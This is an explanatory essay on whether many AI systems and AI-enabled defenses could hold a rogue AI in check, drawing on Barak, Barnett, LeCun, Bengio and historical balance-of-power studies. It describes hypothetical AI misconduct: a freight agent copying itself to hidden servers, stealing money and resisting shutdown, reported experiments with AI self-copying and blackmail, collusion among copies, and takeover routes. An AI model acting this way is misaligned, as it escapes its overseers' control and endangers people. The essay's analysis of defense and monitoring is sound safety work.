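# Balance of Power Among Many AI Systems and AI-Enabled Defense

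## What do people mean by a balance of power among AI systems?

In a balance of power among AI systems, many systems of comparable strength, working for different people and organizations, keep any one of them from seizing control. The phrase comes from the study of international relations, where it describes states that combine against whichever of them grows too strong. Some people who work on AI expect such a balance to protect humanity from an AI system that turns against it. Others expect the balance to fail, though they disagree about how.

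Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent, a program that takes actions on its own, to book ships and pay suppliers. The agent copies itself onto servers the company doesn't know about, steals money to rent more of them, and tries to keep anyone from switching it off. Meanwhile, thousands of other AI systems are working for banks, cloud providers, police forces and private individuals. The bank's systems look for unusual payments, and the cloud provider's look for unusual customers. A government cyber agency runs systems at least as capable as the runaway agent, on far more computers. People who believe in a balance of power expect these other systems to catch the agent, because it is so heavily outnumbered. Skeptics ask whether the other systems would notice in time, and whether they have the same flaw as the agent, since some of them may come from the same developer. Catching the agent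 even a day late might not help much if it spent that day ordering the parts of a pathogen.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk is existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future), argues that AI agents should be compared with people who have state-of-the-art AI tools. An AI agent that made art would be much faster than a human in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use image generators. Grace accepts that agents keep a real advantage in some work, including responding to strategic situations that change quickly. A fight with a rogue system could well be such a situation.

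### The terms of the dispute

An AI system is aligned if it acts as the people responsible for it intend, and misaligned otherwise. A store's refund system that follows the store's policy is aligned. If it learns to mark complaints as resolved without resolving them, because its training rewarded resolved complaints, it is misaligned, even though it threatens nobody. On a World Economic Forum podcast, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes worse cases from experiments, in which systems that learn a newer version will replace them may hack other computers to copy themselves there, or even resort to blackmail.

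An AI system can be aligned without being good. For example, a system that faithfully runs a gang's extortion business is aligned with the gang. People who talk about "good AI" and "bad AI" often confuse the two ideas, and the difference matters when someone counts how many systems would be on humanity's side.

A rogue AI is a misaligned system that acts outside human control and against human interests, like the freight agent after its escape. Defender AI is any AI system that people use to prevent, detect or repel attacks, including attacks by a rogue AI. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay on Bengio's website, says that even if everyone knew how to build safe superintelligent systems, it would remain unclear how to stop people from building rogue ones. If that is right, defender AI would still be useful after researchers solve alignment.

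The feared outcome is a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one actor to defeat all others combined and keep control. Clear historical examples are hard to find. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online reading group's discussion of the idea, and one participant proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires and the first year of the American monopoly on atomic bombs. Others objected that the Spaniards had been helped by diseases and a great many local allies, and that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so the bombing of a few cities might not have defeated it. A rogue AI system that can recruit allies also doesn't need to outmatch everyone by itself. Years later, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that an AI system would have allies too, perhaps as strategic adviser to one human faction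 in a war against the others, and that it might be in charge when the war ended.

An actor that wins such an advantage and keeps it creates a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that stayed in the background and enforced a few rules. Bostrom, a philosopher, thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and he saw considerable benefits in one, since it could end arms races that independent powers cannot end among themselves. But if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. Supporters of a balance of power want to keep the checks that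 exist in a world of many states, where rivals can overtake or invade a badly run state, its people can leave, and its neighbors can serve as a model for reform.

In a multipolar world, several actors hold comparable power and none can dominate the rest, as with the great powers of nineteenth-century Europe. The Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* entry uses a broader definition, requiring only that no single AI or agent takes over the world. A world run entirely by many AI systems, with people holding no power, would still meet that definition. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, suggests that multipolar outcomes are likely to be safer than a single superintelligence because people are less likely to lose their power in them. That may be true, but it does not follow from the definition.

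Finally, the offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending on attack. Suppose the freight agent commands 1 percent of the world's computing power and defender AI commands the other 99. The defenders win easily if each dollar of attack takes two dollars to offset, but the agent wins if it takes two hundred, even though the defenders have 99 times its resources and spend them all on defense. We can therefore tell very little about who would win by counting good and bad systems unless we also know this ratio. A field is called offense-dominant when attack is cheaper than defense, and defense-dominant when defense is cheaper.

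### Where the dispute came from

The idea that AI systems could police one another dates back to at least 2007. In a talk at Stanford that October, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro said that people would probably be too slow to monitor advanced AI but that "AIs could monitor AIs," according to a transcript. He imagined a large ecology of agents and humans under a kind of constitution, in which everyone has an interest in stopping whoever breaks the law. He added that the thinking on this was only beginning.

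A year later, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over several weeks of blog posts about whether one project could outpace the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange; "foom" is their word for an AI system's very rapid self-improvement. Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the gains private until it can enter and undercut most industries at once. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed the public its first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s, the team had lost most of its funding and broken up. Hanson concluded that good tools take thousands of small insights,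 which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a small group that isolates itself falls behind.

Yudkowsky thought an AI system that could rewrite itself would be different, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next. He described this scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement." Hanson replied that to go from unimportant to world-conquering, the system would have to improve by perhaps twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, which hardly any specialist would expect. Yudkowsky answered that his argument did not need a week and would still hold if the takeoff took two years. Hanson said the world might then notice the system after one year and have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could stay secret for two years.

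That exchange already contains the main questions in the present dispute, which are how long the lead lasts, whether anyone else can see it, and whether they can act. Hanson also said that if the runaway system appeared in a world already full of human minds emulated on computers, there would be "lots more stronger creatures to beat." When the two met again in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, Yudkowsky summarized the question as "highly centralized" versus "highly decentralized."

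Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the question to a wider public and devoted a chapter to whether the front-runner in AI development would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The answer depended largely on how fast AI capability increased. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with Bostrom in the comments of a reading group on the book that a very fast jump in capability would lead to such an advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

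The best-known statement of the optimistic view comes from Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made it. He first offered a version as a joke, in a Facebook post tagged as not really serious, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. In the post, LeCun proposes answering a malevolent general AI with a narrow AI built only to destroy it. He argues that, given equal computing power, the narrow AI would win because the general AI would have to spend part of its effort on taking over the world. Muehlhauser did not dispute the joke itself but objected to the word "malevolent," writing that the worry was about systems that harm people as a by-product of pursuing some other goal.

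By 2024 LeCun was seriously arguing that good AI systems would keep bad ones in check. An interviewer from TIME asked him what would happen if attack turned out stronger than defense in a world where anyone could download powerful AI. LeCun said the technology should be spread as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind." Then "it's my good AI against your bad AI." If a system behaved badly, by poor design or on purpose, he expected smarter good systems to take it down, the way police and armies do. The interviewer pointed out that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which open release would take away. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns almost anywhere, yet the police keep their legal monopoly.

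This reply is weaker than the view it defends. Police usually prevail because the state can bring more force than any one gunman, not because it has a legal monopoly on force. LeCun's argument likewise depends on the good systems being ahead, but open release gives both sides the same model. The good side would have to stay ahead through greater resources and faster progress. It may well have these advantages, but that has to be shown. LeCun also holds that AI systems will have no drive to dominate unless someone builds it in, so he expects few rogue systems to begin with. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, and Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, have made fuller cases for related views.

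Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) makes two objections to a related argument, that good AI will win because there are more good people than bad. First, an owner's good intentions do not guarantee that the owner's AI behaves well. Second, a majority of good systems might still lose to a few rogue ones that choose a weapon favoring the attacker. For example, a rogue AI could secretly develop a pathogen and release it all at once, leaving defenders to search for a cure. The risk of infecting themselves partly deters human attackers but would not deter an AI.

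*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The dominance doctrine holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. The extinction doctrine holds that people will lose control of superintelligent AI altogether. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work without letting anyone prevail over all others. Belief in a balance of power fits best with the replacement doctrine, but it does not require modest expectations of AI. A person can expect superintelligent systems, expect some of them to go rogue, and still think that the rest will contain them.

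### The systems that exist in December 2026

No single system leads the field. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The leading developers also have stronger models they have not released.

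In an April talk reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun still called current AI "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and complained that almost no agentic system can predict the outcome of its own actions. He may be right about robots, but the freight agent would do its early damage through payments and servers, where agents already work unaided for long stretches.

So a balance is possible, because there are several suppliers and a very large number of users whose interests differ. But the systems are less varied than they look. The thousands in the freight example could be copies of a few models. Some of the most capable models are also kept inside the companies that made them, and they protect the outside world only if those companies choose to use them that way.

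### What the argument needs

Four things have to be true for the other systems to stop the freight agent and every later rogue, and for people to be better off as a result.

1. There is no runaway leader. The capability lag, meaning the time a follower needs to match what the leader can already do, has to stay short enough that the rest together can still defeat whoever is in front. This applies to the leader's owners as well as to the system, since a company or a state could use an obedient AI to take over.

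2. The other systems do not fail or defect together. They could go wrong at the same moment because they share a cause, such as a flaw in a common model, with no agreement between them; this is correlated failure. Or they could work together against the people they are supposed to serve, which is collusion. In either case the majority that was meant to contain the rogue disappears.

3. Defense keeps pace with attack. The defenders' larger resources have to cover the extra cost of defending, and their response has to come before the damage is beyond repair. It has to do so in every field that a rogue might choose, because strong computer security is no help against a pathogen.

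4. The balance serves people. AI systems could hold one another in check perfectly well and divide the world among themselves, or among the few people who own them. Nobody would have a decisive strategic advantage in that world, and no rogue would have won, but most of humanity would have no say in how it was run.

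## How would many AI systems hold a rogue one in check?

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. Its example is North Korea, which probably has more than fifty nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and may have chemical and biological weapons. If the whole country had been moved 200 years into the past, it might well have ruled the world. Today it is a pariah state that ranks 178th in income per person. Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks humanity would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy us, but that if many actors had superintelligence, the outcome would depend on how much each side had.

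North Korea also shows how limited this kind of safety can be. Nobody has disarmed it, and it could kill a great many people before losing a war. It holds back at least partly because its rulers want to survive. A rogue AI that was just as outmatched, but did not care about survival or had hidden copies of itself, would be harder to contain.

Stories of AI takeover often leave out the progress of everyone else. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, follows a series of increasingly capable systems until one of them takes over. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading system gains almost godlike powers while other people's economies and defenses stay roughly where they were. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and even aging by 2029, and Buterin argues that such a world would have far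 better defenses than ours. That seems right, but if the leading system supplies both the cures and the defenses, the rest of the world has gained little protection against it.

### Counting compute

Barak measures intelligence in compute, the processing power on which AI systems run. People can use compute for attack, for defense, or for neutral work done for profit. Order holds today because police forces, armies and safety agencies have far more resources than criminals, terrorists and rogue states. AI lets both sides do more with the same resources. Barak therefore expects the present order to last as long as the defenders' intelligence dominates the attackers', though he grants that the ratio needed for safety could change.

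Suppose attackers hold 1 percent of the world's compute, defenders hold 50 percent, and the other 49 percent does neutral work such as booking freight. Suppose also that AI multiplies the power of attack ten times more than the power of defense. The effective ratio is then

(50 ÷ 1) × (1 ÷ 10) = 5,

so the defenders are still ahead by 5 to 1. AI would have to favor attack by more than 50 to 1 to wipe out their lead. If they could also draft all the neutral compute in an emergency, the ratio would rise to almost 10 to 1. But if only 5 percent of the world's compute worked on defense to begin with, the attackers would be ahead by 2 to 1, even though 99 percent of all compute still belonged to people who meant no harm.

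It is unclear whether 5 to 1 would be enough. In the comments under *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak says he has in mind rogue systems that are "completely dominated," as North Korea is by the United States, rather than roughly matched, as Russia and the United States are in nuclear weapons. On biology, he thought the world would have a good chance if the equivalent of 5,000 experts worked to foresee and prevent what 50 were plotting. One commenter thought that even this 100 to 1 advantage might fall well short against some engineered bacteria.

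### How damage grows with effort

Barak expects damage to follow an S-shaped curve as an attacker puts in more effort. At first the curve is nearly flat, presumably because ordinary defenses stop or limit weak attacks. Then it climbs steeply, and near the top it flattens again because the last survivors are the hardest to reach. A shift in the balance between attack and defense stretches or squeezes the curve sideways, so the same damage takes more effort or less.

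How reassuring this is depends on how steeply the required effort rises as an attack comes closer to killing everyone. Barak guessed in the comments that destroying 99 percent of the population would be at least ten times as hard as destroying 90 percent, while a commenter put it closer to twice as hard. Neither guess rests on data. Suppose that killing 90 percent takes 100 units of effort, and that each further cut to a tenth of the survivors multiplies the effort by the same factor. If AI then makes each unit ten times as effective, an attacker with 100 units can do what used to take 1,000. On Barak's guess, that raises the death toll from 90 percent to at most 99 percent. On the commenter's guess, killing 99.99 percent used to take only 800 units, so the attacker could leave fewer than a million people alive.

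Barak's evidence for the curve is that killing a thousand people in a single terrorist attack is much harder than killing a thousand in many small ones. The commenter replied that terrorists may see less and less to gain from killing more people.

Barak also doubts that attackers are short of intelligence. He points to Pearl Harbor, September 11 and the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, where more intelligence would have helped the defenders most. He adds that better forecasting might have stopped the attackers from attacking, since such attacks usually fail to advance their aims. The point about defenders is persuasive, because a surprise attack works only if they miss the signs. The point about forecasting is less reassuring, because an attacker that forecasts well will still carry out the attacks that would work.

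### What the model takes for granted

The calculation uses compute as a stand-in for power. Barak is considering the total intelligence an organization controls, rather than individual systems, and he takes that total to be roughly proportional to the organization's compute. But compute is a poor measure of power when quantity cannot make up for quality. A hundred systems that all miss the same software flaw are no better at finding it than one, and an attacker with a better algorithm gets more capability from each chip.

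The model also assumes that the defenders use their compute for defense. Barak wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of all compute to go to safety research, monitoring and reducing harm at all times. He rejects the plan of first building an expert AI researcher and having it solve safety before anyone deploys powerful agents, because he expects no gap between building the researcher and deploying the agents. But companies may well spend less on defense than the world needs, because compute that guards against a rare disaster earns them little in an ordinary year.

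Finally, a single overall ratio assumes that both sides divide their efforts in the same way. Suppose the defenders split their compute evenly among ten fields, including computer security, biology and finance, while the attackers put everything into one. The defenders' lead of 50 to 1 is then only 5 to 1 in that field, and AI's tenfold boost to attack turns it into a deficit of 1 to 2. This example puts numbers on Bengio's objection about the choice of weapon. The defenders can reduce the problem by devoting the most compute to the fields where attack is easiest, and by moving resources if they see an attack coming in time.

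### What defender AI would do

To stop a rogue system, defender AI has to do particular jobs, not just have a large share of the world's compute. Several of these jobs would get in the way of the runaway freight agent described earlier.

AI-enabled defense would find and repair weaknesses before a rogue agent could use them. Many hospitals and city halls cannot afford full-time security staff, but Barak expects AI agents to give even small organizations a team that installs patches and watches the network around the clock. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) add formal verification, which is mathematical proof that code meets its specification, and hardening power grids and data centers.

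Defender AI would also watch for intrusions and suspicious requests. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* quotes the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who used to say that burglars avoid your house because of the alarm, not the lock. If an AI system only refuses dangerous requests, an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds. Monitoring means the attacker must also avoid detection on every attempt. If a plan takes 50 steps, each with an independent 5 percent chance of detection, it has only about an 8 percent chance of going unnoticed. The chances of detection at each step would not be independent if all the monitors had the same blind spot. A rogue that runs its own copy of a model doesn't have to send requests to the model's developer, so defenders would have to detect it from its actions in the outside world.

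For the freight agent, that means the banks' and cloud providers' systems would trace the stolen money and the rented servers. Otto and SammyDMartin also consider filling the economy with aligned systems, so that a rogue system has fewer ways to earn money. They doubt that this would be enough, because theft is lucrative and a takeover may not require much economic activity.

Defenders also have to work out who is attacking. RAND's *Infinite Potential* includes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker correctly emerged as a key need, because the international response depended on it. If a government mistook a rogue AI's attack for a rival state's, the defenders might fight one another.

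Lastly, defender AI would develop countermeasures early. In biology, Otto and SammyDMartin list better surveillance for new pathogens, faster design of vaccines and treatments, factories in many places to make them, and screening of synthetic DNA orders. Barak thinks that if aligned superintelligent systems dominate misaligned ones, they will be the first to discover dangerous technologies, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium, and the world will have time to prepare. He therefore rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the claim that at some level of technology civilization will be devastated by default.

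A head start helps only if people use it, and they can be slow to do so. In one of Barak's examples, researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method of making short fingerprints of digital files, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used MD5 in 2020. AI could shorten such delays by doing the tedious work of replacing old software, but only if the software's owners allowed it.

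### Rivals with goals of their own

Barak's argument requires most of the world's machine intelligence to be on people's side. Matthew Barnett's version could work even if many AI systems were misaligned. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he expects that some AI agents will have goals people do not share and will have reason to hide those goals while people can shut them down. But he also expects such agents to appear before any of them is strong enough to take over the world by force.

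Barnett asks readers to imagine a system whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. If it is about as capable as a human, theft, fraud and violence are poor plans, because they could get it shut down, after which it would acquire no more paperclips. If the law lets it own property and make contracts, it can earn money and buy paperclips openly. He therefore proposes granting such agents a carefully chosen set of legal rights while keeping some controls on them.

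The example is part of a wider argument against the idea that an AI system will gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it. Barnett thinks a unified agent is unlikely to be able to conquer the world while it has competitors of comparable power, since power among people, firms and states has rarely been so concentrated. He adds that even an agent that could win would usually do better by compromise and trade, because war is wasteful and risky. On this view, AI systems obey the law because, like many people, they would lose more than they gained by breaking it.

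How well punishment deters selfish AI systems depends on how often they get caught. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who debated Barnett in the comments, imagines an AI system that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40 percent chance that someone finds out. If it loses everything when discovered, its average outcome is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its current wealth. A system that cares only about the average would go ahead, and the chance of discovery would have to exceed 50 percent to deter it. Capable rivals make discovery more likely, so Barnett's peace among selfish systems also depends on good detection.

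Barnett admits that his argument does not cover a system that wants to steal or do harm for its own sake. He thinks such systems would be a small fraction of the total. Byrnes replies that a small fraction is enough to start a pandemic.

### Keeping the defenders ahead

Barak returned to the subject in July 2026 with *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on how the arrival of advanced AI could go badly wrong. He describes attack and defense as a game. Standard game theory assumes that both players know all the possible moves and can calculate without limit. A much more intelligent player breaks these assumptions, because it can predict its opponent's strategy and has moves the opponent does not know about. Barak expects that if intelligence scales with compute, and good actors have much more compute than bad ones, many fields will favor defense, "assuming it is used wisely."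 He is fairly confident about computer security and less sure about biology.

He wants governments and AI companies to deliberately speed up the development of defensive tools and to give strong models to watchdogs, journalists and ordinary citizens, so that good actors stay ahead. He would also use AI to monitor AI, since he sees no sign so far that current models would secretly side with one another. He opposes reserving the best systems for a few users, partly because failures are more likely to go unnoticed when access is restricted.

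The most powerful systems may not be the well-behaved ones. A commenter on the 2025 essay argued that companies that are careful about alignment will be somewhat slower, so the leading systems at any given time will be misaligned. Barak answered that alignment makes AI more useful, which gives companies a commercial reason to pay for it. The reply was that a scheming system would also look useful until it was too late. Barak is probably right that customers will pay for systems that follow instructions. But they cannot pay extra for loyalty they cannot observe, and his ratio counts a system as a defender only if it stays loyal when it matters.

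Barak grants that a misaligned superintelligence could cause massive harm. He claims only that there is no fixed level of intelligence at which the existence of one misaligned system means doom. So the defenders could win, as he predicts, and an enormous number of people could still die before they did. When the commenter remarked that defeating a rogue AI would be little comfort if it had killed 90 percent of us first, Barak agreed.

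## Why does no single person, firm or state rule the world, and would the same be true of AI?

A balance among AI systems requires power to stay divided among them. Barnett expects that it will, based on reference-class forecasting, which estimates how likely something is from how often it has happened in similar cases. Wealth, company revenue and national power all roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few holders have a great deal and most have little, but a single holder rarely has more than 80 percent of the total.

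The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output at market exchange rates. In 2024 it accounted for 37 percent of the world's military spending, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Walmart, then the largest company by revenue, took in about $680 billion that year, less than 2 percent of the combined revenue of the 500 largest companies.

A skewed distribution doesn't rule out a dominant holder, though. Suppose we rank 200 states by power, and the second has half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The leader's share is then

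1 ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200) ≈ 17 percent.

With only five holders, the same rule gives the leader 44 percent. If power falls off more steeply, with the second holder having an eighth as much as the first and the third a twenty-seventh, the leader has at least 83 percent however many others there are. Barnett's forecast therefore depends on how many strong AI developers there will be and how unequal their power is, and the history of nations is only weak evidence about either.

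Shares above 80 percent are also fairly common in narrow markets. Google handles about 90 percent of search engine queries. No monopolist rules the world, but a large lead in AI could be useful for many more purposes than a large lead in search. Barnett himself accepts that revolutions are a reasonable reference class too, and he put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 percent, which is a high risk for something so harmful.

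Whether the pattern will hold for AI depends on what has caused it. One simple cause is that few people or firms try to rule the world. Grace describes a future in which AI systems trade stocks, direct traffic or make Walmart more profitable without aiming to control everything else. They behave like someone doing a job rather than pursuing one goal by every available means. If most systems turn out this way, takeover attempts will be rare, but the other causes will still have to stop those that occur.

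### Bodies, helpers and organizations

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest," by a secret plot or by joining with others. Even a dictator is vulnerable while asleep. But an AI system can keep copies in many places, so destroying one copy doesn't destroy the system. AI systems could also be far less equal than people are. One developer may well run a thousand times as many copies of its model as another, whereas nobody has a brain a thousand times the size of someone else's. Hobbes's point applies to AI only in that every copy needs a computer, which people can switch off if they know where it is.

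Rulers also need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. Officers of an elite unit balked at storming the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. David Hume had argued 250 years earlier that rulers depend on the opinion of the governed, who always have force on their side. AI systems that obey their owner could replace many of the soldiers, clerks and tax collectors a ruler needs, and a rogue AI could use copies of itself. This is probably the most important difference between AI and earlier candidates for world ruler, because it would remove a check that has worked even inside brutal governments.

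For now, AI depends on people for its hardware. A rogue system that took over a data center would need technicians to replace broken parts and a utility to supply electricity. Within some years it would also need new chips, which come from a few factories with thousands of specialized workers and suppliers in many countries. But these people can refuse to help a rogue system only if they know they are working for one. A technician who replaces a disk for the runaway freight agent sees an ordinary customer that pays its bills. Better robots would also make AI less dependent on people.

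Large organizations are also hard to control. Past some size, a firm spends more on coordinating its people than it gains by adding them, an effect economists call diseconomies of scale. Orders lose some of their meaning at each level, and employees have aims of their own. Suppose a firm has seven levels of management below its chief executive, and each carries out 90 percent of what the level above wants. The lowest level then carries out 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent, of what the chief executive wanted. If AI copies with the same aims raised the figure at each level to 99 percent, the lowest level would carry out about 93 percent. An organization of copies could then grow far larger before its leader lost control. The copies would still have to divide up the work and share information, and even perfectly loyal copies can duplicate or undo one another's work.

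Governments add checks by design. James Madison defended the American separation of powers in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), writing that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Officials in each branch get the legal means to resist the other branches and a personal reason to use them. Even a president with no public spirit may veto a bill because signing it would weaken the presidency.

People could organize AI systems in the same way. In a bank, one system might propose payments, another approve them, and a third have the power to shut down both. If all three are copies of one model, however, this is a little like making one person president, chief justice and speaker of the House. Madison's method needs systems whose aims really differ. It also needs checks that work quickly, because an AI system might finish its work in an afternoon, months before a court could rule to restrain it.

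### Would copies act as one?

Several of these checks fail if copies of an AI system behave as a single agent. Barnett doubts that they will. He argues that competing projects will train their models separately, and that even copies of the same base model will differ after developers adapt them to different uses. He also sees no strong argument that copies would automatically unite. Each might have indexical preferences, meaning preferences about itself, just as a person who wants to be rich would not be satisfied if only their twin were rich.

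His second reply depends on what the systems want. Two copies that each want to own paperclips are rivals. But if both want the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, they have no reason to care which of them makes the paperclips or survives, and either should be willing to sacrifice itself for the other. Barnett's paperclip maximizer is of this second kind. Training might produce either kind, or systems with no such lasting goals.

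The reply about varied training is stronger for models from different companies than for copies of the same model. The most popular model may have millions of copies running, and adapting some to answer customers and others to write code might not change what they would do in a crisis. Experiments are needed to determine how similar separately trained models are.

Others have suggested that AI systems could merge into one agent, because they might coordinate far better than people do. Barnett answers that current systems cannot merge and that their ability to coordinate should improve gradually, so people would see power becoming more concentrated and could act before it went too far. This is plausible if the systems coordinate openly, for example through contracts, but people may not notice the change if the systems learn to coordinate in ways their owners cannot read.

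### Do states unite against the strongest?

In a 1752 essay, Hume credited the ancient Greeks with a policy of supporting the weaker side. Athens helped Thebes against Sparta, but promptly switched sides when Thebes decisively defeated Sparta at Leuctra in 371 BCE. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, made this behavior the center of a general theory in 1979. States have no government above them to protect them, so they resist any state that threatens to overpower the rest. They do so by building up their own strength, which Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024) calls internal balancing, or by forming alliances, which it calls external balancing.

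Waltz wrote that "as nature abhors a vacuum, so international politics abhors unbalanced power." According to a 2019 Oxford University Press blog post, he derived the idea from the European state system and the global system that followed it, where repeated attempts at lasting domination had failed, but he thought it held in every century. If he was right, a leading AI power should expect the others to combine against it.

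Nine scholars tested the theory outside modern Europe and published the results in an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007). Three of them also edited a companion book of eight case studies, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). The cases run from the Assyrian empire, around 900 BCE, to East Asia in 1900 CE, and include ancient India and China, the Greek city-states, Rome, and the Americas before and after the Spanish conquest. Because the theory predicted that balances would be the normal result, the editors looked at whether power stayed divided and whether states at least tried to stop a rising leader.

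Time and again, a single power came to dominate. Kaufman and colleagues counted a state as dominant if it controlled most of the system of states around it, even if it fell short of world conquest. Rome qualified, although the Parthian empire and many German tribes stayed independent. By that standard, they concluded, many accepted ideas about how power balances itself fail once cases from outside Europe are considered. Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and also rejected the idea that balance is the normal condition of international relations.

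In *Survival of the Weakest*, Levine and Modica (2022) divided the history of India, China and Europe into 15 periods between about 200 BCE and 1839. One power dominated its region in 5 of the 15 periods, or about 20 of the 57 centuries covered across the three regions. Domination took up about two-thirds of the time in China but only a tenth in India. A balance of power was therefore more common than domination in these data, but domination was too common to count as an exception.

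No state has ruled the whole world, but for most of history no state could reach all of it. States have fairly often come to dominate the region they could reach. An AI system connected to the internet can reach nearly every country from the start, so the lack of a world ruler in Barnett's reference class is weaker evidence that no AI system would become one.

### Why balances fail

Stopping a rising power takes a lot of resources, and other states benefit whether or not they help, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Political scientists call this buck-passing. States may also be unsure who the real threat is. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) describes how some states join the stronger side for a share of the gains. An ambitious state can encourage such behavior by bribing its opponents or making separate deals with them. Qin, one of seven major states in ancient China,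 broke up the alliances against it and then conquered the other six between 230 and 221 BCE.

These problems could recur with AI. Companies might each wait for a competitor or a government to pay for defense, and a leading company could offer its rivals cheap access to its best model. The threat would also be harder to see than an army, since a developer can keep its strongest system secret. But AI negotiators and monitors might help the weaker parties agree faster than diplomats could.

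Copying the leader's methods can also restore a balance, but it often comes late. Kaufman and colleagues point out that reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt powerful people inside it, who resist the reforms. AI developers may copy one another more easily than kingdoms copied armies or tax systems. How much copying helps depends on how long it takes and how much the leader can do in the meantime.

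Levine and Modica try to explain the balances that lasted with a mathematical model in which two societies fight over land while outsiders look on. The outsiders can interfere in the fight but are hard to attack, as England was after about 1400, protected by the Channel and its navy. They have reason to prevent either society from winning outright, because a single winner would be a greater danger to them. One power dominated in all four historical periods with weak outsiders, but in only one of the eleven with strong outsiders. This fits the model closely, though Levine and Modica judged the strength of outsiders largely from rough population figures and had to sort noisy evidence into two categories, strong and weak.

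It is hard to say who the outsiders would be in a conflict among AI systems. A government with its own chips and models, running in data centers cut off from the internet, would probably come closest. If Levine and Modica are right, a few such protected systems could do more to keep a balance than a much larger number that an attacker can reach.

Whether states balance against a leading power also depends on what kind of power it is. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, argue that balance-of-power theory fits the land powers of Europe but not the global maritime system, because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory. They are therefore not puzzled that states formed no grand coalition against the United States after the Cold War. American power has still met some resistance. Writing for the Cato Institute in 2023, Joshua Shifrinson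 noted that the United States seemed fully occupied with China despite a defense budget approaching $1 trillion. A leading AI company would at first look more like a sea power than like Napoleonic France. Its rivals might happily buy its services, and could depend on those services by the time the company wanted more than their business.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Many of the Aztec empire's millions of subjects resented paying it tribute, and the neighboring state of Tlaxcala was an enemy it had never conquered. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés at first, then joined him. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the Aztec capital, killing many of them, and Tlaxcala took in the survivors. Smallpox then killed a large part of the capital's population. Fewer than a thousand Spaniards took part in the final siege in 1521, alongside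 tens of thousands of local allies.

Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men, 168, when he met the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532. Atahualpa had just defeated his half-brother in a civil war. Pizarro captured Atahualpa in an ambush, collected an enormous ransom, executed him, and marched on the capital with help from the losing side and from peoples the Incas had conquered. Many Incas eventually realized that the Spaniards meant to stay and besieged them in Cuzco for months in 1536, but by then it was too late to drive them out.

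Neither conqueror began with anywhere near 80 percent of the region's power. They won by joining existing quarrels, and their allies supplied most of the force because they saw a local enemy as the greater danger. Their choice was reasonable, since they could not have known how many more Spaniards would follow. A rogue AI could similarly offer one government an advantage over another, and a government losing a war might accept even if it understood the risk.

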